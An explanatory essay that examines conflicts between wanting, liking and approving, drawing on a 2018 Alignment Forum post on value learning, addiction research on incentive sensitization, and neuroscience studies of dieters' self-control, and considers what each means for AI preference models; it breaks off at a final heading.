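# Conflicts between wanting, liking and approving, and what they mean for models of human preference

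## The examples of inner conflict and the argument drawn from them

A woman on a diet can enjoy the cake she has decided not to eat. An addict can crave a drug that stopped giving him pleasure years ago. Someone else likes playing the guitar and thinks it a good use of an evening, but goes months without playing. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have all studied conflicts of this kind, partly because they make it unclear which of a person's attitudes should count as a preference. This is a practical problem for people who build AI systems, because many such systems learn what to do from evidence of what people prefer. A system that records the addict buying the drug has quite different evidence from one that asks him whether he would like to quit.

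*Wanting* is the motivation to seek something out, whether or not the person expects to enjoy it; neuroscientists call this incentive salience. *Liking* is the pleasure a person feels when they have or do the thing. *Approving* is the considered judgement that something is worth doing, or fits one's goals and self-image. Each is a *preference type*, with its own ranking of the same options. A dieter can like cake but disapprove of eating it, an addict can want a drug without liking it, and a guitarist can like playing and approve of it without wanting to play.

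Everyday English uses "want" more loosely. "I want to lose weight" reports a goal, and people say it sincerely while feeling no pull towards the salad. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), the neuroscientist Kent Berridge puts 'wanting' in quotation marks when he means the pull, which cues such as a smell can trigger, and omits the marks when he means a cognitive desire for a goal. Ordinarily the pull adds urgency to the desire, but either can occur without the other. In *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* (2011), the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates how much the pull depends on surroundings. He has no desire for pizza at breakfast, though he would probably like it if he had some.

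In a conflict between types, a person holds two different rankings at once. A dieter likes cake more than fruit but approves of fruit more than cake, and deciding what to eat does not change which she likes more. Many hard choices involve no such conflict. Someone choosing between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby may agonise over it, but she is weighing rent against travelling time within a single ranking. A change of mind does involve two rankings, but one replaces the other, as when a man who loved his motorbike at twenty sells it at forty and does not miss it.

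The dieter can weigh taste against health, decide for health, and then eat the cake while still thinking that the decision was correct. A sceptic could say that she too is only trading taste against health. That seems right as a description of her deliberation, but it doesn't explain why she then acts against her decision.

### The 2018 post and its table

The argument that such conflicts matter for AI appeared on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning* (Nandi, 2018) proposed that a system learning human values should treat wanting, liking and approving as separate things to learn. The post appeared on 13 November 2018 under Nandi's name alone, but three people wrote it. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Literature Review*, a survey of AI safety researchers' theories of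 human values, identifies them as Sabrina Kavanagh, Erin Linebarger and Nandi Schoots, the "Human preferences" team at a research camp in Prague that year.

Nandi begins with five examples:

- a dieter who prefers not to eat fattening food but still enjoys it;
- addicts who no longer enjoy their drug;
- a friend who says he doesn't want help, but does;
- a conversation with someone racist, in which one hopes to change his mind and also to make him feel bad, although shaming him makes it unlikely that he will change;
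- activities that people have trouble staying engaged with, such as exercise, which someone may enjoy and have good reasons for and still feel no motivation to start.

Nandi reads all five as competition between preferences of different types, then gives an example for every combination of plus and minus. Nandi says a 2011 blog post by Alexander inspired these examples. *Wanting vs Liking*, the forum's topic page by Nesov, Byrnes and Muehlhauser, lists related posts from as early as 2010.

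| Liking | Wanting | Approving | Example from Nandi |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Experiencing love |
| + | + | − | Eating chocolate |
| + | − | + | Many hobbies |
| + | − | − | Eating foie gras |
| − | + | + | Running just before the runner's high |
| − | + | − | Addicts who no longer enjoy their drug |
| − | − | + | Working |
| − | − | − | Torture |

### Faces, choices and words

Nobody can observe these attitudes directly, so Nandi proposes proxies for each. Facial expressions, body language and answers to questionnaires are proxies for liking. What people choose is a proxy for wanting, and what they say they approve of is a proxy for approving. Economists have long called a preference inferred from choices a *revealed preference* and one inferred from words a *stated preference*. Revealed preference is convenient because it lets economists treat preferences as black boxes, as Sotala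 (2016) describes it in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. An economist can record that people buy tea when coffee gets more expensive, and build a working model of the market without asking why anyone drinks either.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a similar method in machine learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, a rule that gives each state or action a number, and the system learns by trial and error to maximise the total. (A *utility function* in economics is much the same, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.) Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. Suppose a program has a record of a taxi driver's routes. It can try one reward function that favours quick arrival, another that favours avoiding tolls, and a third that favours passing a certain bakery. For each, it works out how a driver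 seeking that reward would drive, and it keeps the function whose predicted routes best match the real ones.

The match depends on an assumption about how well the driver pursues his goals. A detour past the bakery could mean that he likes the bakery or that he is lost. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that the existing techniques all assumed that people are optimal, which he called "clearly false". The host, Daniel Filan, said that finding out what people are trying to do requires finding out how they are trying to do it.

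Nandi sketches how to collect all three kinds of evidence about the same things. The designer of a household robot would list the possible states of a living room, record the owner's facial expressions as he uses the room, infer a reward function from his behaviour, and ask him to rate numerically how much he approves of each state. Without a common list of states, a disagreement between his expressions and his ratings might only mean that he was reacting to one thing and rating another.

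Preferences are still central to how developers train AI systems. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the dominant approach in AI alignment theory and practice is to define human values through preferences. A research brief from the Technical University of Munich, IEAI (2026), describes models that learn from ranked or compared outputs and from feedback from people or other models, and cautions that people's actions may not reflect their actual desires.

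### The argument in steps

Nandi does not number the argument, but it has a clear order:

1. People hold preferences of several types about the same options, and these types can compete.
2. Each kind of evidence tracks mainly one type: expressions track liking, choices track wanting, and statements track approving.
3. A *single-source preference model*, one that infers what a person prefers from one kind of evidence only, therefore sees only part of the person.

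Nandi illustrates the conclusion with two examples. A system that relies on what people say will encounter people who lie, leave things out or don't know their own preferences. If it relies on behaviour instead, it may watch a dieter with little willpower and infer that she prefers to eat as much sugar as possible.

These are different kinds of trouble, and it is the dieter who carries the argument. Lies and omissions are faults in the measurement of one thing, and better questions could in principle remove them. The record of the dieter's eating may contain no fault at all. She did eat the sugar, and a camera in the kitchen would only confirm it. However good the record of her choices becomes, it may still leave out her judgement that she should have stopped. ("As much sugar as possible" is too strong, though. If she lapses twice a week, her choices show a preference for sugar on two evenings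 and against it on five.)

Sotala had made a similar objection two years earlier to defining human values as a utility function. He used the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of an addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it, and argued that a utility function, as a black box, cannot represent the conflict or what the person feels. Nandi also pairs each attitude with a source of data, which extends the objection from how values are defined to what a system using a given source will get wrong.

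### How far the types come apart

Nandi concludes that wanting, liking and approving "are independent" because the table has an example of every combination. But the examples show only that two of the signs do not determine the third. That is enough to refute the simple theory that people want whatever they like and approve of whatever they want, but it does not show how often the signs differ. People come in all eight combinations of tall or short, heavy or light, and strong or weak, yet height, weight and strength tend to go together and partly share their causes. Nandi allows for some of this, noting that people may get more pleasure from things they approve of.

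Filling all eight boxes also does not show that the mind has three systems. In *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, Alexander tries to explain wanting and liking with a single learning process, in which liking is how reward feels and wanting is how the resulting motivation feels. His example is a beginner at golf who keeps playing while enjoying very little of it. An occasional good hole rewards him at irregular intervals, a pattern that is especially good at keeping people at an activity. Alexander warns that formal research favours two separate systems. But Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), also argues for a common root. On his theory, one specification of a goal, inherited or learned, makes an animal work for a reward and also produces the emotion when the reward arrives, and he calls the dissociation between the two "apparent". Brain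 experiments bear on who is right, but Nandi's argument does not depend on the answer, because it requires only rankings that disagree, and a single process could produce those.

How often these conflicts occur matters more. According to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, a 2019 review, wanting and liking should generally rise and fall together but diverge in particular situations, most prominently addiction. A model based on choices alone leaves out little about someone whose wanting, liking and approving agree on nearly everything. Nandi claims that relying on one proxy will "often" leave a system with an incomplete picture, but a table of possible cases cannot show that this happens often. The concern is strongest where conflicts are common, as they plausibly are with food and unfinished projects, or where they are rarer but do great harm, as with drugs.

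Two of the five opening examples also fit the scheme badly. The friend who refuses help may be proud, in which case he wants the help but disapproves of leaning on others, and his refusal expresses a real judgement. Or he may only be polite and have no objection to being helped, in which case he is misreporting his preference and there is no conflict between types. Anyone deciding whether to help him move would need to know which, and the example leaves it open. In the example of the racist, a person might want both to shame him and to persuade him, approve of both, and find that shaming him gets in the way of persuading him. That is a trade-off between two goals, like the one between the rent and the travelling time. It would be a conflict between types if the speaker felt an urge to shame him but judged it wrong, but Nandi does not describe it that way.

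### What each kind of evidence tracks

The link between choice and wanting looks like the strongest of the three, partly because Nandi defines wanting as something that "always has to precede acting". If that is part of the word's meaning, choices always reveal wanting, because whatever a person does counts as something they wanted. A shopkeeper who empties the till for an armed robber would count as having wanted to empty it. The definition also conflicts with the table, which lists working as something people approve of but do not want. Most people with jobs do go to work, so by the definition they must want to.

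Nandi also equates wanting with incentive salience, which makes the link between wanting and choice an empirical one that can fail in both directions. The dieter who stares at the cake and walks away wanted it, but her choice doesn't show that. The employee who gets up at six for a job he doesn't want in this sense seems to act on something closer to what Berridge calls a cognitive desire. Williams and Rhodes (2023) warn in *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* that behavioural measures of wanting confound the motivation with the behaviour. Researchers also measure wanting by asking people to rate it.

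Sotala describes a children's test which shows that choices can be badly misleading about what someone wants. In "Less Is More", a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two. She points at one tray and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the five, although they understand the rule. Interpreted as a revealed preference, this would mean that they prefer two treats to five. Sotala presumes that the children were not happy with the result, but notes that the researchers did not report their reactions. The children most likely pointed at the bigger pile because it attracted them, so the choice is misleading even about which treats they wanted.

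Choices can also be evidence of what a person approves of. A dieter who buys no biscuits on Saturday because she knows she would eat them on Sunday night is acting on her judgement. A model given her choices from the whole week therefore has some evidence of the conflict, which it would lack if it were given only Sunday's.

Measuring feelings from faces has other difficulties. Williams and Rhodes point out that if subjective experience is part of a feeling, no recording of muscles or heart rate can measure the feeling directly. They also recommend establishing a person's usual mood first, because someone who shows displeasure during exercise may be reacting to it or may feel that way most days. Nandi's scheme has the same problem with a scowling taxi driver. Questionnaires depend on introspection instead, which Berridge does not treat as a gold standard. In one experiment he reviews, psychologists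 flashed happy or angry faces at thirsty volunteers too briefly for them to notice. The volunteers' ratings of their own mood did not change, but they poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and would pay more for it, after happy faces than after neutral ones. Angry faces had the opposite effect.

Nandi's scheme also uses people's statements as evidence of two attitudes, with questionnaire answers measuring liking and ratings measuring approval. Which attitude a statement reflects depends on the question. A dieter asked "How pleasant was that?" and, thirty seconds later, "Was that a good idea?" will give different answers. Statements can also express wanting, as in "I'm dying for a cigarette." So each type of attitude is only loosely paired with one source of evidence, and a designer who relies on statements has to decide what to ask about.

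### From one source to part of the person

The conclusion must also be weakened, because a single source can carry traces of several attitudes. A model could recover some of what, according to the argument, it must miss, if it starts from the right assumptions about how people choose. A program that allowed for weak will might treat the dieter's empty cupboard as evidence of her judgement and her late-night trip to the petrol station as a lapse. On AXRP, Shah described research that tried to have the program learn people's biases from data instead of assuming they have none. This approach has limits. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported in 2018 that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone does not separate a person's values from their biases. The program therefore needs more than the record of choices to identify the petrol station trip, rather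 than the empty cupboard, as the lapse.

How much the missing part matters depends on how the preference model is used. A supermarket deciding how much chocolate to stock can go by purchases and ignore customers' regrets. But when a household assistant orders chocolate for its owner, its estimate of her preferences will change what is in the cupboard, and so what she eats.

Nandi adds that a system with only one proxy cannot tell when its measurement is wrong, whereas a system with several can flag conflicts between them and ask the person for confirmation. This is sensible advice for dealing with faulty measurements, but it does not fit well with the rest of the argument, in which facial expressions, choices and statements may disagree because the person is divided, even though every measurement is correct. Asking is reasonable in both situations, but Nandi pairs statements with approving,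 so a dieter's answer would be evidence mainly of what she approves of.

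## How wanting separates from liking in addiction

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists thought that people started taking a drug because it was pleasant and, once tolerance developed, kept taking it to avoid withdrawal. On this account, addicts always want the drug for the pleasure or relief they expect from it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) lists facts this account fails to explain. Nicotine is not strongly pleasurable and cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, but people become addicted to both. Many people who complete detoxification relapse months or years later, long after withdrawal has ended.

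The two psychologists published their alternative, incentive-sensitization theory, in 1993. They defend it in the 2024 review, so they describe rival theories from an opponent's point of view.

### The theory in three steps

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. The theory concerns the mesolimbic dopamine system, which runs from the midbrain to areas such as the nucleus accumbens, a region important for motivation. In susceptible people, repeated doses of a drug make this system more reactive, so that the same dose releases more dopamine than before. Researchers call this sensitization, the opposite of tolerance. Susceptibility varies with genes, sex, hormones and past stress, and many users may never become sensitized. Of people who try heroin, 25 to 40 per cent become addicted, while fewer than 4 per cent of patients prescribed opioids for pain go on to problematic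 use.

Researchers have also found that sensitization persists for months to years after the last dose, in rats and in people, whereas withdrawal fades within days or weeks. Rats that had taken cocaine for six or more hours a day showed sensitization when tested 30 days after the cocaine stopped. Some critics had doubted that sensitization lasts because they saw none in such rats, but Robinson and Berridge think that tolerance had been masking it. Sensitization is strongest in rats that take cocaine in binges with pauses, as human users tend to.

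The last step is that dopamine makes animals and people want rewards, particularly when they encounter a cue for them, without making the rewards more pleasant. If all three steps are right, a susceptible user will feel a growing pull towards the drug whenever something reminds him of it, regardless of whether his enjoyment of it changes.

This wanting comes in bursts and depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically begin to crave a cigarette only towards the end of a long flight. Some drug users go after pebbles that look like lumps of the drug. A researcher measuring how strongly someone wants a drug will therefore get different results in different places.

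### Rats with almost no dopamine

Sensitized addicts don't enjoy each dose more or get the same enjoyment from less of the drug, as they would if dopamine produced pleasure. Most neuroscientists in the 1980s believed that it did, and at first Robinson and Berridge agreed.

Experiments on taste changed their minds. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and so do apes, monkeys and rats, so an experimenter can look for signs of liking in a rat's face. Robinson and Berridge describe rats in which an injected toxin had removed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the striatum, the region that includes the nucleus accumbens. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when experimenters ran a sugar solution into their mouths, the rats showed the normal signs of pleasure. They could still learn to dislike the sweet taste, and then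 gaped at it, so these signs were not fixed reflexes. Stimulating dopamine made rats pursue and eat more food, but they showed no more pleasure in it.

Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, offers a rough human parallel. Patients who have become apathetic about rewards still give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. Without medication, patients are also less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. That changes with drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Up to 45 per cent of patients on them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex. (This is the top of the range, and an urge is not yet an addiction.)

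Some patients crave L-dopa, a medication that the brain turns into dopamine, and visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions, but they do not necessarily like it more than other patients do. When researchers scanned such patients, those who released more dopamine after a dose also reported more compulsive wanting, but not more liking. This is probably the best human evidence for the third step, because the urges begin only after a doctor has prescribed a drug that acts on dopamine.

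### Rats that seek out shocks

The rats without dopamine liked something they did not pursue. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, produced the opposite case. They worked with the central amygdala, a region that helps animals register rewards and threats. They made neurons there responsive to light and implanted an optical fibre so that a laser could activate them. The test chamber contained a metal rod wrapped in electrified wire, and the laser came on whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod.

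Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. Many kicked bedding towards it, which rats do to defend themselves against predators. The other rats touched it an average of five times on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third, and got a shock each time. They flinched as much as the controls, which suggests that the shocks still hurt. When a barrier blocked the way, these rats climbed over it about five times per session. They also worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks. Anyone who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they preferred shocks to safety.

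The rats don't seem to have put up with the shocks just because they liked the stimulation. Warlow and colleagues also paired the laser with a dummy rod that gave no shocks, and the rats took no special interest in it, although it offered the same stimulation.

In a follow-up, *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) traced the effect to amygdala neurons that carry the D1 dopamine receptor. Rats with laser-responsive D1 neurons took about 14 shocks a day, against fewer than two for controls. About 60 per cent of these rats would also work for the laser alone, so for them the stimulation was itself a reward, which partly reopens the question of whether the laser's own appeal explains the effect. The rats that ignored the laser by itself still took about 14 shocks a day, compared with 17 for those that worked for it. That comparison group had only four rats, too few to rule out some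 contribution from the laser's appeal, but this appeal can hardly be the whole explanation.

Both studies show that an animal can strongly want something that hurts it. But most of the attraction disappeared when the laser was off, so the experiments do not reproduce the lasting change that the theory attributes to drugs.

### Choosing a drug without noticing it

People can also be wrong about what they are choosing. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which Fischman let cocaine users press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day the choice was between salt water and a dose of cocaine too small to produce any pleasure, arousal or detectable effect on the heart. The users said both buttons delivered placebo and often insisted they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed more for the cocaine. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a tiny dose of morphine they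 called placebo, but would not work for an actual placebo.

Robinson and Berridge interpret the experiment as showing wanting without conscious desire or conscious pleasure. But Berridge also holds that emotional reactions can occur without awareness, so the users may have liked the tiny dose without knowing it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that choices can differ from reports than that wanting can differ from liking. It is still a problem for Nandi's suggestion that a system should ask people to confirm their preferences when its measurements conflict, because these users would have answered sincerely and been wrong.

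Outside the laboratory, people's reports of craving help predict their drug use. In a meta-analysis that Robinson and Berridge cite, a one-unit increase in measures of cues and craving was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse.

### Addicts who still enjoy the drug

Robinson and Berridge claim that in addiction, wanting grows out of proportion to liking, whether liking falls or stays the same. In the stronger, popular version of their theory, addicts want drugs they no longer enjoy. Nandi uses such an addict in both the opening examples and the table. Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame for the confusion, because a graph in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline. They drew it that way to accommodate colleagues who thought addicts raise their doses because the pleasure is wearing off. But people might equally take more because they have grown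 used to a drug's unpleasant effects, and they wrote in the same paper that there was very little objective evidence of a loss of pleasure.

A ten-year study of drinkers in Chicago supports the weaker claim. *Subjective Responses to Alcohol in the Development and Maintenance of Alcohol Use Disorder* (King et al., 2021) tested how 190 young adults responded to alcohol and to a placebo, and repeated the test five and ten years later. The dose was 0.8 grams per kilogram of body weight, about four American standard drinks for a 70-kilogram person. Among participants who developed alcohol use disorder, wanting rose over the decade while liking stayed high and stable. According to an editorial in the same journal, *Neurobiological Models of Alcohol Use Disorder in Humans* (2021), those who reported the most stimulation, liking and wanting at the start were the most likely to develop the disorder.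 So pleasure may help explain who becomes addicted, even if it does not explain why their wanting keeps growing.

A drinker like this belongs in a different row of Nandi's table. If he disapproves of his drinking, he fits the row for eating chocolate, which people like and want but disapprove of. A system that monitored his face for signs of pleasure would detect many. Unless it also had evidence of his disapproval, it would have no reason to treat his choices as a poor guide to his preferences.

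In *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"*, File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022) looked for a similar pattern in an online survey of 749 people. Participants said which of 14 substances and activities, from alcohol to shopping and work, they had overdone in the past year, and 679 named at least one. They then imagined a scene for each, such as sitting in front of their favourite drink, and rated how they would feel and how much willpower they would need to resist. The researchers used the willpower rating to measure wanting because, they reasoned, someone recovering from a drinking problem may truthfully say that he doesn't want a drink and still struggle to refuse one.

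The more intensely people used a substance or pursued an activity, the more willpower they expected to need to resist it beforehand and abstain afterwards. The standardised regression coefficients, where zero means no relationship, were 0.23 for resisting and 0.48 for abstaining. The question about abstaining specified 24 hours, which may have raised the second figure. Liking fell slightly with intensity, with coefficients of −0.09 before the activity and −0.07 during it, although the abstract describes it as unchanged.

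File and colleagues questioned volunteers once, so they could not observe anyone's wanting increase. Their measure also can't distinguish a strong pull from poor self-restraint, since either may make a person need a lot of willpower. It is also less clear that the theory extends to every compulsive activity. *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* (Sassover, Kushnir and Weinstein, 2024) found that people with compulsive sexual behaviour wanted to watch explicit films, but that more explicit films did not make them want to watch more.

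### Dopamine and opioids in healthy volunteers

Some experiments on people without addictions fit the theory less well. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption of social and nonsocial rewards*, gave 131 volunteers a dopamine receptor blocker (amisulpride), an opioid receptor blocker (naltrexone) or a placebo. The volunteers squeezed a handle to improve their chances of getting chocolate milk or a caress on the forearm, while electrodes recorded activity in the muscles that produce smiles and frowns.

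Amisulpride and naltrexone both reduced effort for the milk, to average scores of 75 and 74, against 80 on placebo. Neither reduced effort for caresses in the same way, or changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards. Naltrexone seemed to weaken smiling at the rewards people liked, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Robinson and Berridge would expect amisulpride to reduce effort. The similar effect of naltrexone is a problem for the simpler view that dopamine produces wanting and opioids produce liking, but not for theirs, since they accept that opioids also contribute to wanting.

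The next trial is harder to explain. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, Soutschek, Weber and colleagues (2021) used the same two drugs and asked volunteers how much they wanted and liked everyday items such as batteries and candles. Naltrexone lowered the average wanting rating to 4.5 out of 10, from 4.9 on placebo, and did not change liking. Amisulpride had no robust effect on either. Each group had about 40 people, and naltrexone's effect only just reached statistical significance.

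A defender of the theory could reply that rating a candle reflects a considered desire and little of the pull that a cue triggers. The results from Korb and colleagues give this some support, since amisulpride changed how hard people squeezed but not what they said they wanted. But if ratings are poor evidence of the pull, that also weakens the ratings that favor the theory, from the Chicago drinkers and the Parkinson's patients who craved L-dopa.

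Research on music more directly contradicts the general claim that dopamine does not affect pleasure. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), 27 people took L-dopa, a placebo and the dopamine blocker risperidone in separate sessions. L-dopa increased their pleasure in music and their motivation for it, and risperidone reduced both. Opioids also seem to matter. *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids* (Mallik, Chanda and Levitin, 2017) found that naltrexone dulled both positive and negative emotional responses to music. One possible explanation is that wanting and liking are harder to separate in music than when sugar is already in a rat's mouth, because a listener enjoys one phrase while anticipating the next.

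None of these trials tested sensitization, because a single pill doesn't reproduce the effects of years of drug use. But they do cast doubt on how cleanly wanting and liking correspond to two separate chemicals. The Chicago drinkers' wanting still rose while their liking stayed level, even if both turn out to depend on dopamine.

### Rival explanations of drug use

Someone could accept that wanting and liking can separate but doubt that sensitization is the main cause of addiction. The cause matters for preference models because an observer who sees a man buy heroin should draw different conclusions about his preferences depending on why he buys it.

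#### Relief from withdrawal

Opponent-process theory, a more exact form of the older account, still has proponents. They hold that a drug's pleasant effect causes an unpleasant reaction that brings the user's mood back into balance. With repeated use, this reaction grows stronger and lasts longer, until the user takes the drug mainly to escape it. If so, buying heroin shows that the user wants to feel better, and medicine that relieved the withdrawal might satisfy the same preference.

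Robinson and Berridge agree that many addicts take drugs to escape distress, and add that withdrawal can increase wanting. If distress were the main cause of addiction, however, relieving it would end the addiction, but many people relapse when they are not in distress. They cite a study in which cocaine users showed no lasting mood disturbance during 28 days of abstinence. Opponent-process theorists attribute the distress largely to a stress chemical called CRF. Yet rats do not avoid stimulation of CRF signals in the amygdala or nucleus accumbens, and if anything seek it out.

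A related view is that addicts have too little dopamine activity and so get less pleasure from everything. Its supporters point to brain scans showing fewer D2 dopamine receptors in addicted people. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use could have caused the loss, that some studies do not find it, and that many of the same people react unusually strongly to drug cues. They also suspect that laboratory conditions keep sensitization from showing. Cocaine users show a sensitized dopamine response when they can prepare the drug with their usual equipment, but not when it is missing.

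#### Habit

Perhaps addicts act out of habit, without wanting anything in particular. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a good way to avoid smoking, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He always lit a cigarette after eating, and had done it without noticing. If addiction were like this, drug use would be weak evidence of the user's present preferences, and a system that ordered more cigarettes for Guthrie would be supporting his routine rather than satisfying a preference.

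Laboratory researchers test for habit by making a reward less valuable, for instance by feeding an animal until it is full, and seeing whether the animal keeps working for it. Robinson and Berridge object that an animal might persist for other reasons, including intense wanting. They also point out that habit fits badly with how people obtain drugs, since an addict may have to raise money, find a dealer and negotiate a price, and may face different problems each day. Some habit theorists now add that addictive habits feel like something one must do. Robinson and Berridge think this makes motivation part of the explanation again. But Robbins, a habit theorist, has compared the feeling to the urges of Tourette's syndrome, which he thinks are probably not motivated.

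#### Weakened control

Addiction may also result from weak self-control. Drugs can impair the frontal areas of the brain that people use to control impulses and weigh consequences, and some people have weak self-control before they take any drugs. An addict's wanting might then be ordinary and lead to drug use only because his self-control is weak. An observer who judged the strength of his wanting by his drug use would overestimate it.

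Robinson and Berridge have long accepted that impaired control contributes to addiction, and maintain only that sensitized wanting is the main source of the urges that need controlling. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from behaviour, because strong urges with normal restraint can lead to the same purchase as normal urges with weak restraint. Impaired judgement also makes it harder to correct for lapses by asking addicts what they approve of, because if addiction affects how a person weighs the future, it may affect their answer too.

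#### Choice and compulsion

Other theorists argue that addicts choose drugs much as people choose anything else, a view that economists have formalised as the theory of rational addiction. Addicts respond to threats and rewards, and often choose when to take drugs. Many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop by themselves in their thirties or forties. On this view, buying heroin reveals a preference, as any other purchase does, and the buyer's later regret does not show that he preferred something else when he bought it.

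Robinson and Berridge propose that addiction involves *motivational compulsion*, in which an abnormally strong urge distorts the process of choosing. They concede that addiction is not compulsive in Aristotle's sense, in which an outside force such as a strong wind carries a person along and he contributes nothing. They compare motivational compulsion to starvation, in which people obsess about food, dream of it and find any food in reach almost irresistible, although nobody forces them to eat.

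They add that a recovering addict may have to resist temptation many times, while a single failure can lead to relapse. Someone who had a 99 per cent chance of resisting each temptation, independently of the others, would have only about a 37 per cent chance of resisting all of a hundred. He would refuse 99 times for every lapse, on average, so an observer who simply counted choices would conclude that he strongly preferred to stay off the drug. If the count included a relapse and a long binge, the observer could conclude the opposite.

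The dispute is partly about words. Both sides agree that addicts make choices and respond to incentives, and Robinson and Berridge distinguish compulsion from ordinary temptation by its degree of intensity. They can explain why many users quit by saying that those users never became strongly sensitized, but this explanation would be circular if quitting were the only evidence for it. Robinson and Berridge therefore need a measure of sensitization that does not depend on whether people quit, and reactions to drug cues may provide one. In a study of heroin users, those whose attention was drawn most strongly to heroin cues were more likely to relapse within the next three months.

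## Why dieters eat what they have decided not to eat

A dieter who eats cake usually wants it and enjoys it but disapproves of eating it. Addicts, by contrast, may crave a drug that gives them little pleasure. The dieter's conflict, like that of a drinker who still enjoys alcohol, would not show in her purchases or facial expression.

A craving often begins with a cue. In *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists and Weight Loss*, Rutigliani, Cross and colleagues (2026) write that company, memories or the sight of food can set off cravings, as can hunger, stress or tiredness. A dieter may have given up pastries on Sunday evening, after dinner, with none in sight. On Tuesday she passes a bakery before dinner and has only a second or two to remember why she gave them up.

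### Taste before health

In *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009) studied the food choices of 37 people who said they were dieting. Each dieter lay in a brain scanner and rated 50 foods for taste and health in separate rounds, some starting with taste and others with health. The researchers then picked one food that the dieter had rated neutral on both, and asked her to choose between it and each of the other foods. At the end, they carried out one of her choices at random, so every choice could have consequences.

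Nineteen of the dieters considered both taste and health, and turned down most foods that they liked but had rated unhealthy. The other 18 seemed to choose on taste alone, even though they had rated the same foods for health earlier in the session.

The scans showed a similar difference. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, rose with the value a dieter placed on a food. This activity reflected both taste and health in the successful dieters, but only taste in the others. A second area, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, was more active when dieters resisted temptation than when they gave in. Hare and colleagues concluded that this area adjusts the value signal so that health counts. If they are right, a dieter's judgement affects what she eats only when it changes how much she values the food.

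The difference in choices between the two groups is unsurprising, because the researchers had used those choices to sort people into groups. Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Can we have a second helping?*, repeated the experiment with 80 dieters in the Netherlands. Only six met all the original criteria for successful self-control, and 66 met none. Recruitment may partly explain why so few did, since the original dieters had all recently lost weight or kept it off, and only six of the Dutch dieters had.

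Scholz and colleagues relaxed the criteria to get a group of 15 self-controllers, and again found a value signal that reflected both taste and health in that group but only taste in the rest. They found no significant difference between the groups in the dorsolateral area. The evidence that many dieters leave health out of their valuations is therefore stronger than the evidence about which part of the brain normally includes it.

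One possible reason is that dieters start to weigh a food's effect on their health later than its taste. Sullivan, Hutcherson and colleagues (2015), in *Dietary Self-Control Is Related to the Speed With Which Attributes … Are Processed*, model a choice as a running total that leads to a decision when it reaches a threshold for "yes" or "no". Suppose that a food is slightly tasty and very unhealthy. Its taste starts to push the total towards "yes" after half a second, and its effect on health starts to push it towards "no" after one second. If the total reaches "yes" early, the dieter eats something she would have refused if both had started together, although she cares as much about her health as ever.

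Sullivan and colleagues asked 28 students to fast for four hours, rate 160 foods and read a short text about healthy eating. The students then made 280 choices between pairs of foods, mostly by moving a computer mouse towards the one they preferred. The researchers used the path of the mouse to calculate when taste and health each began to influence its direction. Taste did so about 195 milliseconds earlier on average. Differences in this timing accounted for 13 to 39 per cent of the differences in self-control between students.

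*Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference* reports a smaller gap in another sample, with averages of 899 milliseconds for taste and 1,044 for health. Making health information more prominent also seems to help. In *Calorie Labeling Promotes Dietary Self-Control*, 178 people made healthier choices when they could see each food's calorie count, though the labels may have given them new information as well as reminding them of what they knew.

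According to Caltech's *Cake or Carrots?*, a news article about the students' experiment, some differences in diet may arise "not from preferences, but from the amount of time" people take to process information. But mouse movements may measure that time poorly. *Can Mouse-tracking Reveal Attribute Processing Speeds in Dietary Self-control?* reanalysed the data and concluded that the foods' attributes were linked to the mouse's path mainly because both were correlated with the final choice. A student who cares mostly about taste will tend to steer towards the tastier food from the start, so taste will appear to come first even if he considered taste and health at once.

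This objection matters for anyone who infers preferences from choices. If a dieter starts to consider health late in a decision, her quick choices understate how much she values it. If she considers it in time but gives it little weight, those choices may represent her preferences quite well.

### Choosing a snack a week ahead

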